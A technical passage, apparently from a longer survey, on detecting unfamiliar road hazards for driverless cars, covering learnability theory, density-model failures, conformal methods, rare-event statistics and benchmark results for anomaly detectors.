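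This method handles the sofa well, which weakens the case that a car must detect novelty in order to drive alone. But it has physical limits. Laser beams 0.2 degrees apart are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a brick can sit between them. A method that looks for things sticking up may also miss a pothole. And any method that ignores what things are will treat the harmless empty bag in SAE International's example of remote assistance as an obstacle.

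A deeper limit is that these methods may not show whether the car should drive on. An occupancy method treats a line of traffic cones as a row of small obstacles, and if the gaps are wide enough the car can drive through, although a human driver would understand that the lane is closed. A novelty score may not help either, because cones are common, and a network that has learned them well will classify every pixel as part of a familiar object. Flood water could well trigger a detector because its surface is mirror-like, but the alarm would mean only that the road looks unfamiliar. Lidar might return points from the surface, points from something reflected in it, or nothing at all, and the car could not determine from any of these readings whether the water is five centimetres deep or a metre.

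## What theory says about detecting and counting rare events

Every detector described so far has blind spots. Learning theory helps determine whether these are defects of particular designs or would affect any design. Statistics helps determine how much driving it takes to measure very rare events. Many of the results are pessimistic, but some of their assumptions don't fit real driving well.

### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

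A detector's developers have plenty of familiar examples but no unfamiliar ones, unless they train it with sample outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when familiar examples are enough for a detector to learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. They use PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard mathematical account of when a machine can generalise from examples.

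Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the inputs on the road is unfamiliar. A rule $h$ that flags some inputs and passes the rest has the error

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the share of familiar inputs that it flags and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it passes. (The full version also counts familiar inputs that the model puts in the wrong class.) Call one pairing of familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones a "world". Detection is learnable over a collection of worlds if some procedure, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the error of the best available rule in every one of them. The word "every" makes this hard. The training data look the same whatever turns up later, so the procedure must settle on one rule for all of it.

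A detector fails most simply when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. To a camera, an empty grey bag and a lump of concrete can look identical. Suppose bags make up 10% of familiar inputs, concrete makes up 50% of unfamiliar inputs, and everything else is easy to tell apart. If $\alpha$ is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar, flagging every grey lump gives an error rate of $0.1(1-\alpha)$, and passing every one gives $0.5\alpha$. Flagging is better when $\alpha$ exceeds one sixth, but collecting more familiar examples doesn't help the detector choose, because they contain no information about $\alpha$.

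Fang and colleagues turn this into a general test. Detection can be learnable only if, for every $\alpha$,

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where "inf" means the lowest value that any available rule can reach. In the example the right-hand side is zero, because a rule that flags nothing never errs on familiar inputs and a rule that flags everything never errs on unfamiliar ones. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the left-hand side is 0.08, so the test fails. It follows that no procedure works over the collection of all possible worlds, except in the trivial case where there is nothing to choose between.

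Dropping the threshold and asking only for a good ranking does not remove the problem. The usual measure of a ranking is the AUC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input looks more suspicious to the detector than a random familiar one, and it does not depend on $\alpha$. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUC. Suppose that concrete resembles bags and that some other unfamiliar object resembles a folded tarpaulin. Among familiar things, the best ranking for detecting concrete puts bags as the most suspicious, and the best ranking for detecting the other object puts tarpaulins there. A procedure with no advance information about either object can't produce both rankings.

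Better sensors can remove some overlap. Radar may well tell concrete from a bag. Even with no overlap at all, though, Fang and colleagues show that detection is not learnable over all such worlds if the available rules have finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can split in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks generally have a finite one, which in normal supervised learning is good news.)

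Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove the restriction on the rules. However many familiar examples a procedure has, infinitely many possible worlds are consistent with them but differ in which inputs between those examples are familiar. A cautious rule therefore flags too many familiar inputs, and a relaxed one passes too many unfamiliar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no procedure can get its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in all of these worlds, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If a tenth of inputs are unfamiliar, this minimum is 0.09, compared with an error of 0.10 for a detector that never flags anything.

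### The conditions under which learning works

A simple procedure works, however, if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar one. It draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example, accepts any input that falls inside a ball, and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the balls cover more of the familiar region.

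Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the familiar region can be any size, the procedure eventually succeeds, but no number of examples set in advance is enough for every possible case. If the region has a known maximum width, such a number can be given. They obtain similar results without a fixed gap, provided that either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs have a smooth enough density. They suggest that practical detectors may do better than the pessimistic theorems imply because real data have such favorable properties.

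For a car, it matters whether the gap is measured in raw pixels or in a network's features. Take a Cityscapes image of an empty street, with about 2.1 million pixels and three colour values each. Brightening every value by 10, on a scale from 0 to 255, moves the image a straight-line distance of about 25,000. Adding a sofa 50 pixels wide and 40 high that changes each of its values by 100 moves it only about 7,700. The slightly brighter image is therefore about three times as far from the original as the image with the sofa, so a useful gap, if there is one, has to be in the network's features. With $d$ features, halving $\tau$ can multiply the number of balls needed by up to $2^d$, which is about a million for $d = 20$.

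Fang and colleagues also find that, for common kinds of network and worlds without overlap, detection is learnable with a suitable network exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result offers little reassurance in practice because the number of possible Cityscapes images has about 15 million digits.

Fang and colleagues' most practical condition applies when a developer has a limited set of familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule comes close to the best possible result on both the familiar inputs and every unfamiliar distribution in the collection. "Flag anything solid that stands on the road surface" might be such a rule if the collection consists of fallen cargo, but not if it also includes floods. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work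 everywhere, and that near-OOD detection, where unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones, remains an open problem.

These theorems show that a detector trained only on familiar data cannot be guaranteed to catch whatever it encounters without further assumptions about what that might be. They don't give an error rate for an actual car, because they cover situations that never occur on a road and give a missed empty bag the same penalty as missed concrete.

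### Why an unfamiliar image can look more probable

An alternative is to flag improbable inputs. A generative model learns a density $p(x)$ from training images, and an image unlike them should have a low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a model that computes densities exactly. They measured the result in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value with the model. Fewer bits mean the model assigns the image a higher likelihood.

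| Training images | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Items of clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models assigned higher likelihoods to a kind of image they had never seen than to the kind they had trained on. The gap was about 3,300 bits per image, summed over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The histograms showed that the whole set had shifted, so the gap did not come from a few odd images. Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way. The effect ran in only one direction, and a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs.

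For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap by the average and spread of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model. A made-up example with normal distributions shows how a difference in spread can produce such a gap. Suppose each pixel value has the same average in familiar and unfamiliar images, but a standard deviation of 10 in the familiar ones and 1 in the unfamiliar ones. Under a perfect model of the familiar images, the log-density of a value that deviates from the average by $x$ is a constant minus $x^2/200$. The average penalty is 0.5 for familiar values and 0.005 for unfamiliar ones. Over 3,072 independent values, the unfamiliar images therefore have a log-density about 1,500 natural-log units higher on average. By this reasoning, density models trained in clear weather could do badly on fog, since it flattens an image towards a uniform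 grey.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes the same problem using the typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall. A standard bell curve in $d$ dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, or 55 for $d = 3072$. The paper proposes flagging inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. This would catch the flat images in the invented case, but not an unfamiliar image with an ordinary density. The method's results on the same pair of image sets also varied drastically from one generative model to another.

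Others attribute more of the problem to the models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that a model of the wrong shape will naturally assign too high a density to some inputs, and gives an example in which a fitted bell curve peaks at a value that is highly atypical of the data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also attribute the failures to estimation error. In Fang and colleagues' summary of the argument, very small errors in the density are enough to cause failures, even where familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) leaves open which explanation is right, partly because certain energy-based models do give such outliers a lower density.

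Bad fit can't be the only cause of the problem in every case, because the model in the bell-curve case was perfect. Where bad fit is the only cause, better models will fix the problem.

### The charge that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a broader complaint. The quantity a detector needs is the probability that an input is unfamiliar, and by Bayes' rule

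$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

A density model of familiar data supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio that an ideal detector would use. In one example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 on either side, so it raises mostly false alarms on the left, where few unfamiliar values occur. Its AUC is about 0.855. A wrong model, centred far to the left, flags only large values and reaches 0.921, but choosing it would require already knowing where the unfamiliar values lie.

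Detectors that use a classifier's features have a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

To find out how much of this error a better score could remove, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUC was more than 0.05 below perfect on a hard test set. They call this remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear oracle might do better. They also found that keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage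 points on average. But the useful features differed from one unfamiliar set to the next, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar images to expect can't choose them in advance.

Scores based on the network's output measure doubt about which known class to choose. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, such scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. (In driving benchmarks, FPR95 is instead the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies.) The scores also poorly separated unfamiliar images from familiar photographs that contained several objects, with an AUC of around 0.6.

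Adding an extra "none of these" class did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training with sample outliers improved detection on most of their tests, but it cut the network's accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. That is a bad trade-off for a car, which has to drive through rain as well as detect it.

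These experiments used photographs of objects, not road scenes, and whether this is the "wrong question" depends on what the car needs. It needs a warning when its models may be wrong in a way that matters, rather than a report of which distribution an input came from. Uncertainty between two known classes is sometimes a good reason to slow down, and it can also expose some of the familiar but badly learned signs that Hodge and colleagues place in the holes of a model. The complaint is strongest for confident mistakes, because then neither uncertainty nor an unusual feature signals the error.

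### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, do give a guarantee, and it holds for any score. The developer sets aside $n$ familiar calibration examples with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, higher meaning stranger. For a new input with score $s$, compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and raise an alarm if $p$ is at most a chosen level, say 0.01. With 999 calibration frames, this means an alarm whenever no more than nine of them score as high as the new one. If the new frame is familiar, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking (ties only make alarms rarer), so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

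The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration frames and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. This assumption fails when a car calibrated in daytime first drives at night. Successive video frames also fit it poorly, because they are nearly identical. The 1% false-alarm rate is an average, so it may not hold in each kind of weather. If a tenth of driving is in rain, false alarms on 0.5% of dry frames and 5.5% of wet ones average 1%.

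At ten frames per second, even a 1% false-alarm rate allows 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour with this method requires at least 35,999 calibration frames and probably a much less sensitive detector.

More importantly, the guarantee covers false alarms but not missed anomalies. A detector that assigns scores at random satisfies it, yet flags only about one sofa in a hundred.

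### Failure-free miles and the rule of three

A developer who can't prove that a car will notice rare events can instead drive it and count failures. Suppose the car fails with a constant probability $p$ in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of no failure in $n$ miles is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $pn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. Any failure rate above $3/n$ would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so $3/n$ is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

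Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied it to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its developer needs

$$\frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The test is hard to pass even for a good car: one with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of getting through 275 million miles without a death.

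More common outcomes need far fewer miles to test. Kalra and Paddock put the injury rate for human drivers at 77 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet could show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Because 275 million miles are needed, a developer can't yet use death counts to rule out that its car is dangerous, but this isn't evidence that it is. The bound also applies only to the same car on the same mix of roads. New software may change $p$, and miles without a death in a dry city are weak evidence of how safe the car is in snow.

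### Estimating the surprises nobody has seen

A record of past surprises also contains some information about future ones. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet has logged 50 surprises on the road:

| Kind of surprise (invented) | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Strip of tyre | 14 |
| Ladder | 9 |
| Deer | 8 |
| Mattress | 6 |
| Flooded dip | 4 |
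| Wheeled bin | 3 |
| Horse, canoe, hay bale, fallen street lamp, shopping trolley, parade | 1 each |

Six of the 50 events are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a kind not on the list is

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{6}{50} = 12\%$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $N$ is the number of events. To see why, take one event out of the log at random and pretend that it comes next. Its kind is missing from the other 49 only if it occurred once, and this is so for six events out of 50. If the fleet meets a surprise every 10,000 miles, it should expect a new kind about every 83,000.

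With only six such events, the estimate is rough, and it assumes that the roads stay the same. It also depends on how finely somebody sorts the log. Grouping the horse and the deer as "large animals" would lower the estimate to 10%. The most awkward limitation for driverless cars is that a log contains only what someone or something noticed, so a car that drove past the canoe without registering it adds nothing to the count.

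### Heavy tails and the curse of rarity

Engineers usually deal with surprises by finding one, fixing the software and continuing to drive. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may never make a car safe enough, because there may be too many kinds of surprise and each may be too rare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100,000 kinds of surprise and each occurs once in a billion miles. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles, and fixing one kind lowers the total rate by a thousandth of one per cent. If a fleet drives 100 million miles, it will meet about 9,500 kinds, and if engineers fix all of those perfectly, the rate of surprises will fall by only 9.5%. About 90% of the surprises in the fleet's log would be the only one of their kind, so a Good-Turing estimate would show that about 90% of the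 original rate comes from kinds the fleet has not yet met.

If there were instead only 100 kinds, each turning up once in a million miles, the total rate would be the same, but the fleet would meet each kind about 100 times in the same distance and end up with practically nothing left to fix. Koopman's argument therefore depends on the shape of the tail, which can be learned only from data. From the heavy-tailed case, he concludes that cars must cope with novelty in general and be able to detect that they are facing a surprise. This is one of the more direct arguments for treating detection as a limit.

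Henry Liu and Shuo Feng add in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that rarity hinders learning as well as measurement. Safety-critical events are rare and depend on very many variables (positions, speeds, weather, the intentions of other people), so most driving data contain little information about them. If one second of driving in a million matters, then 999 out of 1,000 training batches of a thousand seconds contain nothing relevant. For measurement, a standard statistical result is that estimating a small probability $p$ with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about $100/p$ trials, or two billion miles for a kind of crash that happens five times in 100 million miles.

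### Two replies

One response is to simulate rare events more often than they occur. In importance sampling, a simulator draws situations from a distribution $q$, in which dangerous situations are more common than in the natural distribution $p$, and weights each result by $p(x)/q(x)$ to correct for the difference. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in a million miles and the car crashes in 5% of them. Estimating that crash rate by direct counting takes two billion miles. If the simulator includes the cut-in on one mile in ten, each crash gets a weight of $10^{-6}/10^{-1} = 10^{-5}$. A crash then occurs on about one simulated mile in 200, so 20,000 simulated miles give the same precision. Feng, Liu and colleagues, in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), reported speed-ups of between a thousand and a hundred thousand times with a more elaborate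 method of this kind.

The correction works only if $q$ gives some probability to everything that matters under $p$. If nobody put a canoe into the simulator, canoes add nothing to the estimated crash rate, however many miles the computer runs. Importance sampling therefore helps with events that are rare but known, not with Koopman's unknown ones, and its results are only as good as the simulated traffic and sensors.

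The other reply to Koopman's argument is that a car needs few different responses, even though the kinds of surprise may be almost endless. If the events in the invented log are sorted by response instead of by object, braking for something solid or steering round it covers the tyres, ladders, mattresses and bins, the animals, and all the one-off objects, which together make up 45 of the 50 events. Keeping out of water covers another four. The last is the parade, where the car has to wait or follow a marshal's signals. This is the only response that occurs once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event needs a new response is 1 in 50, or 2%, compared with 12% for a new kind of event, though an estimate that rests on one parade deserves little weight. In the heavy-tailed example, a single response that dealt with 99% of the 100,000 kinds would cut the rate of surprises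 from one in 10,000 miles to one in a million miles, without anyone having to list those kinds.

Some responses can come before the event. Schmidt and colleagues mention driving slowly near parked cars because a child may appear, which doesn't require detecting the child first. A proof that no detector catches everything therefore doesn't show that cars need one that does. For the shared response to work, the car must still detect that something is there early enough to brake, and it must be safe to stop, which it may not be on a fast road with a lorry close behind.

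## Controlled tests of detectors

No theorem gives the error rate of an actual detector, so researchers measure it. They mark every anomaly in a set of road scenes, then measure how many the detector finds and how much ordinary road it flags by mistake. The best detectors now score above 95% on several such tests, but working out what that means for an alarm in a moving car takes some arithmetic.

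### How researchers build the tests

The most direct way to test a detector is to photograph real objects placed on real roads. The Lost and Found collection does this with 42 types of small hazard. Researchers can presumably place such objects only on roads they control, and Genilotti and colleagues criticize the collection for the lack of variety in its roads. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a widely used pair of tests, includes a similar test called ObstacleTrack, with small obstacles on a limited set of streets. The other test, AnomalyTrack, uses photographs from the internet with larger anomalies anywhere in the scene.

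Pasting objects into existing images takes less work than staging them on a real road. Fishyscapes overlays foreign objects on ordinary Cityscapes images, which gives perfect labels but also leaves traces of editing that a detector might pick up instead of the object. A second part of Fishyscapes reuses real scenes from Lost and Found. Other researchers relabel existing images. BDD-Anomaly labels motorcycles, bicycles and trains as anomalies, although any driverless car fit for the road would have been trained to recognize them.

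Researchers can put an obstacle anywhere in a simulator without endangering anybody. Bogdoll and his colleagues built AnoVox with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Genilotti and colleagues chose AnoVox partly because it contains both normal and anomalous frames, and its anomalies lie where a car would drive. An earlier simulated dataset, StreetHazards, has 250 anomalies, some of them unrealistic and in places that don't matter for driving.

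*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes two challenges built on dashcam clips of unstaged hazards, including kangaroos, wild boar, drifting smoke and plastic bags. The first challenge, COOOL, also has labels for the driver's reactions, so researchers can compare a detector's timing with a person's.

| Test | Material | Task | How researchers judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes | Street images with pasted objects; real scenes with small obstacles | Mark anomalous pixels | Average precision, FPR95 |
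| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Internet photographs; obstacles on real streets | Mark anomalous pixels | Average precision, FPR95 |
| AnoVox, as Genilotti and colleagues used it | 1,850 simulated camera frames from 10 scenes, about 14.8% with an anomaly | Flag images and mark pixels | AUROC, average precision, F1 |
| COOOL | Over 200 dashcam videos | Detect the driver's reaction; identify and describe the hazard | Separate scoring of each task |
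| 2COOOL | About 700 dashcam videos | Estimate time to hazard, type and severity, then write a report | Similarity to reference texts, human ranking |

AlShami and colleagues call novel scenarios "one of the most critical barriers to real-world deployment". Their clips can't test this claim, because a collection of hazards doesn't show how often cars encounter them or what else keeps driverless cars off the road.

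### AUROC, average precision and FPR95

A detector ranks pixels from most to least suspicious, and a threshold cuts the ranking in two. Recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous. The usual scores summarise the ranking as follows:

- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the same measure as the AUC in the discussion of theory, applied here to pixels.
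- Average precision (AP) is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. If $P_n$ and $R_n$ are precision and recall after the first $n$ pixels of the ranking, then $\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$.
- FPR95 is, as before, the share of normal pixels that the detector wrongly flags at 95% recall. Lower is better.

In an example with ten pixels, the two anomalous ones rank first and fourth by anomaly score. Of the 16 pairs of one anomalous and one normal pixel, 14 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.875. Precision is 1 at the first anomaly and 2/4 at the second, so the AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The highest threshold that catches both anomalies also flags two of the eight normal pixels, or 25%.

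If normal pixels are a hundred times as common, so that 200 out of 800 rank above the second anomaly, the AUROC and the false-positive rate stay the same. But the AP falls to 0.505, because precision at the second anomaly is 2/202.

Anomalies are far rarer than this in real road data. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses a lidar test in which 87,499 of 193.9 million points are anomalous, or about one in 2,200. A detector that caught 95% of them and flagged 1% of the normal points would have a precision of about 4%. *ReinSeg* therefore treats average precision as the main score.

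A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly. In tests by Genilotti and colleagues, PaDiM with a large feature network reached a pixel-level AUROC of 0.99 but an average precision of 0.28.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, present a detector that estimates how probable each patch of an image is, using features from large pretrained networks, and then averages the scores within object outlines. The outlining step also works as an add-on to older detectors such as UNO, from 2024. *LARAD* (2026) describes a detector that also reasons about the layout of the scene. These are among the best recent scores, in per cent:

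| Test | Detector | Average precision | FPR95 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | SAFe | 99.6 | 0.004 | Delić and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes, real objects | UNO with outlining | 89.1 | 1.1 | Delić and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes, real objects | SAFe | 81.3 | 11.0 | Delić and colleagues |
| ObstacleTrack | SAFe | 95.5 | 0.04 | Delić and colleagues |
| AnomalyTrack | LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5 | *LARAD* |
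| PANIC, another set of road scenes | SAFe | 94.9 | 23.4 | Delić and colleagues |
| AnoVox | CFA | 68 | Not reported | Genilotti and colleagues |

The same detector does much better on pasted objects than on real ones. This may be because pasting makes the task easier, as suspected, or simply because the real objects are smaller. On PANIC, SAFe ranks most anomalous pixels near the top, which raises its average precision. But the last few per cent rank so low that catching 95% of the anomalous pixels means also flagging almost a quarter of the normal ones.

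Published results for the real-object part of Fishyscapes conflict. *LARAD* reports an average precision of 93.55 for PixOOD, a 2024 detector, while Delić and colleagues report 40.6. They may have scored different images or different parts of the images. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) reports that the standard scores count only pixels on the road and pavement, and ignore sky, buildings and trees. That can't be quite right for AnomalyTrack, where anomalies may be anywhere. The paper also scores whole frames from the 1,203 evaluation frames of Lost and Found, to show how detectors behave off the road. Rankings on this part of Fishyscapes mean little until someone explains the difference between the PixOOD results.

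Progress on the SegmentMeIfYouCan tests was fast and then slowed. He and colleagues report that older detectors based on softmax confidence or Mahalanobis distance score below 12 out of 100 on an object-level measure for small obstacles, where a 2023 detector scores 69.8. On the pixel-level measure, however, RbA, another 2023 detector, had an average precision of 95.1 on ObstacleTrack, and SAFe raised this to 95.5 three years later. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to measure further progress on that test.

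Pixel scores also favour large objects. If an image contains a sofa of 2,000 pixels and a distant brick of 50, a detector that finds the whole sofa and misses the brick has caught 97.6% of the anomalous pixels. Delić and colleagues also scored SAFe on whole road obstacles. Its average precision was 66.7 when an outline that half overlapped the true one counted as correct, and 41.7 on the benchmark's stricter main score. Object-level scores are closer to what a car's planning software needs, and by that measure detection still has much room to improve.

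Genilotti and colleagues tested eight detectors in *AD4AD* (April 2026), and most could tell an image with an anomaly from one without. FastFlow and Dinomaly had AUROCs that round to 1.00 for whole images. Locating the anomaly within the image was harder. The best average precision for pixels was 0.68, from CFA, which compares patches with stored normal ones. PatchCore scored 0.99 on images but between 0.02 and 0.09 on pixels, depending on the feature network. Dinomaly, one of the better detectors at locating anomalies, tended to miss distant or tiny objects and made errors on curved roads. Missing distant objects matters a lot because a warning becomes less useful as the car gets closer to the object.

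Some of the detectors with the best scores are too slow to use while driving. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 107 metres in that time. The small version of Dinomaly runs much faster, on an ordinary processor, and its score of 0.66 on AnoVox shows that a fast detector need not be much worse than the slow ones in the same comparison. That score can't be compared with SAFe's 95.5, which comes from a different test.

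### New streets and new cameras

A detector that has learned what is normal in one place may raise alarms everywhere else. ISSU, a large benchmark with its own training set, measures this directly. Delić and colleagues compare detectors trained on ISSU's own streets with the same detectors trained on Cityscapes, and test both on ISSU. For obstacles in its "static" subset, the FPR95 changed as follows:

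| Detector | Trained on ISSU | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 1.2% | 90.8% |
| EAM | 1.6% | 93.4% |
| RbA | 1.7% | 68.9% |
| PixOOD | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| SAFe | 1.5% | 1.7% |

After the move, UNO had to flag nine tenths of all normal pixels to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, which made it useless at that threshold, even though it scores 96.3 on AnomalyTrack. The results for PixOOD and SAFe barely changed, probably because both use frozen features learned from a very large and varied image collection. This stability is progress that the headline scores don't show. But when the task was to detect anomalies in general, rather than obstacles on the road, SAFe's average precision on the static subset fell from 58.8 to 32.1.

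In 2023, Henriksson and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis score for rejecting pixels on three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. The AUROC was about 0.88 on new Cityscapes images, but it fell to between 0.61 and 0.73 on images of American streets from another collection and to between 0.54 and 0.69 on images of Israeli streets. Under their example risk limit of 15%, the network that performed best on the American images could label 98.7% of the pixels in the Cityscapes images but only 0.6% in the American ones.

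Scores also fell to between 0.61 and 0.69 on Audi's images from south-eastern Germany, and Henriksson and colleagues attribute much of the loss to differences in camera position and labelling. A developer who moves the camera from the roof to the windscreen may therefore have to test the detector again. Neither comparison isolates the effect of weather, so neither measures how much accuracy a detector would lose in snow.

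### From a score to alarms per hour

The 360 false alarms an hour that a 1% rate allows at ten frames per second look even worse beside the rarity of real anomalies. Suppose an anomaly is in view for five seconds once in 100 hours of driving. Of the 3.6 million frames, 50 contain it. A detector with 95% recall flags 47.5 of these on average, along with about 36,000 normal frames, so the share of flagged frames that are true is

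$$\frac{47.5}{47.5 + 36{,}000} \approx 0.13\%.$$

The same calculation makes a very good test result look much weaker. On AnoVox, FastFlow's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for whole images was 0.97. Genilotti and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test images themselves, which inflates every detector's score. If precision and recall were both 0.97 and 14.8% of the test frames contained an anomaly, the detector flagged about 0.5% of the normal frames. With one five-second anomaly in 100 hours, the same detector's precision would drop from 97% to about 0.26%.

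Pixel scores are even harder to convert into a rate of false alarms, because they don't measure whether the false pixels are clumped or scattered. SAFe's 0.04% on ObstacleTrack amounts to about 280 false pixels per frame, assuming an image the size of a Cityscapes frame with road covering a third of it. If those pixels clump into patches of 2,000, the car sees a false obstacle in every seventh frame, or more than once a second. If they are scattered specks, a simple filter removes them. ObstacleTrack also can't be used to measure how often a detector raises an alarm on an empty road, since every image in it contains an anomaly.

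One remedy for false alarms is to have the car act only if an alarm persists, for example for three frames in a row. If each frame independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. This would leave about four false alarms in 100 hours, and the real anomaly would almost certainly still be detected, since it has 50 frames in which to trigger the rule. The third flagged frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres in that time.

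A shadow that triggers a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose every false alarm lasts two seconds, or 20 frames. The 36,000 flagged frames then amount to 1,800 separate alarms, or 18 an hour, and the three-frame rule removes none of them. Requiring 21 flagged frames in a row would remove them all, but it would delay the warning by at least two seconds. If the detector also misses 5% of frames at random, the rule would never fire for about 22% of real anomalies. Allowing a few gaps would catch most of those anomalies but would not shorten the delay by much.

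Whether a car can wait two seconds for an alarm depends on its speed. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which tests braking in simulation, counts a frontal collision as preventable only if the need to brake arises at least $v/6 + 0.4$ seconds before contact, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. That is 2.7 seconds at 50 km/h and 6.0 seconds at 120 km/h. If an anomaly is visible for five seconds before contact, a car at 50 km/h has 2.3 seconds to spare, just enough for the 21-frame rule. At 120 km/h, even an instant alarm would come too late for the collision to count as preventable.

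A car doesn't have to stop at every alarm. It could ease off the accelerator at a weak one and brake only if the evidence grows stronger. False alarms would then be less disruptive, which makes the false-alarm calculation less unfavorable to detectors. But this graded response depends on the car's planning software, and tests on still images can't measure it.

### Whose anomalies the tests contain

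The false-alarm problem would remain even if the test anomalies were a perfect sample of those on the road. Researchers used a crate they had available, a striking photograph they had found, or an object from the simulator's library, so the test anomalies don't represent any particular population.

The mix of anomalies in a test can change a detector's recall considerably. Suppose a detector catches 60% of tyre strips, which are dark and lie flat on dark tarmac, and 98% of all other anomalies. If tyre strips make up 5% of the anomalies in a test, its recall is 96.1%. In the invented log of 50 surprises from the discussion of Good-Turing estimates, they make up 28%, so its recall would fall to 87.4% and the share of anomalies it misses would more than triple.

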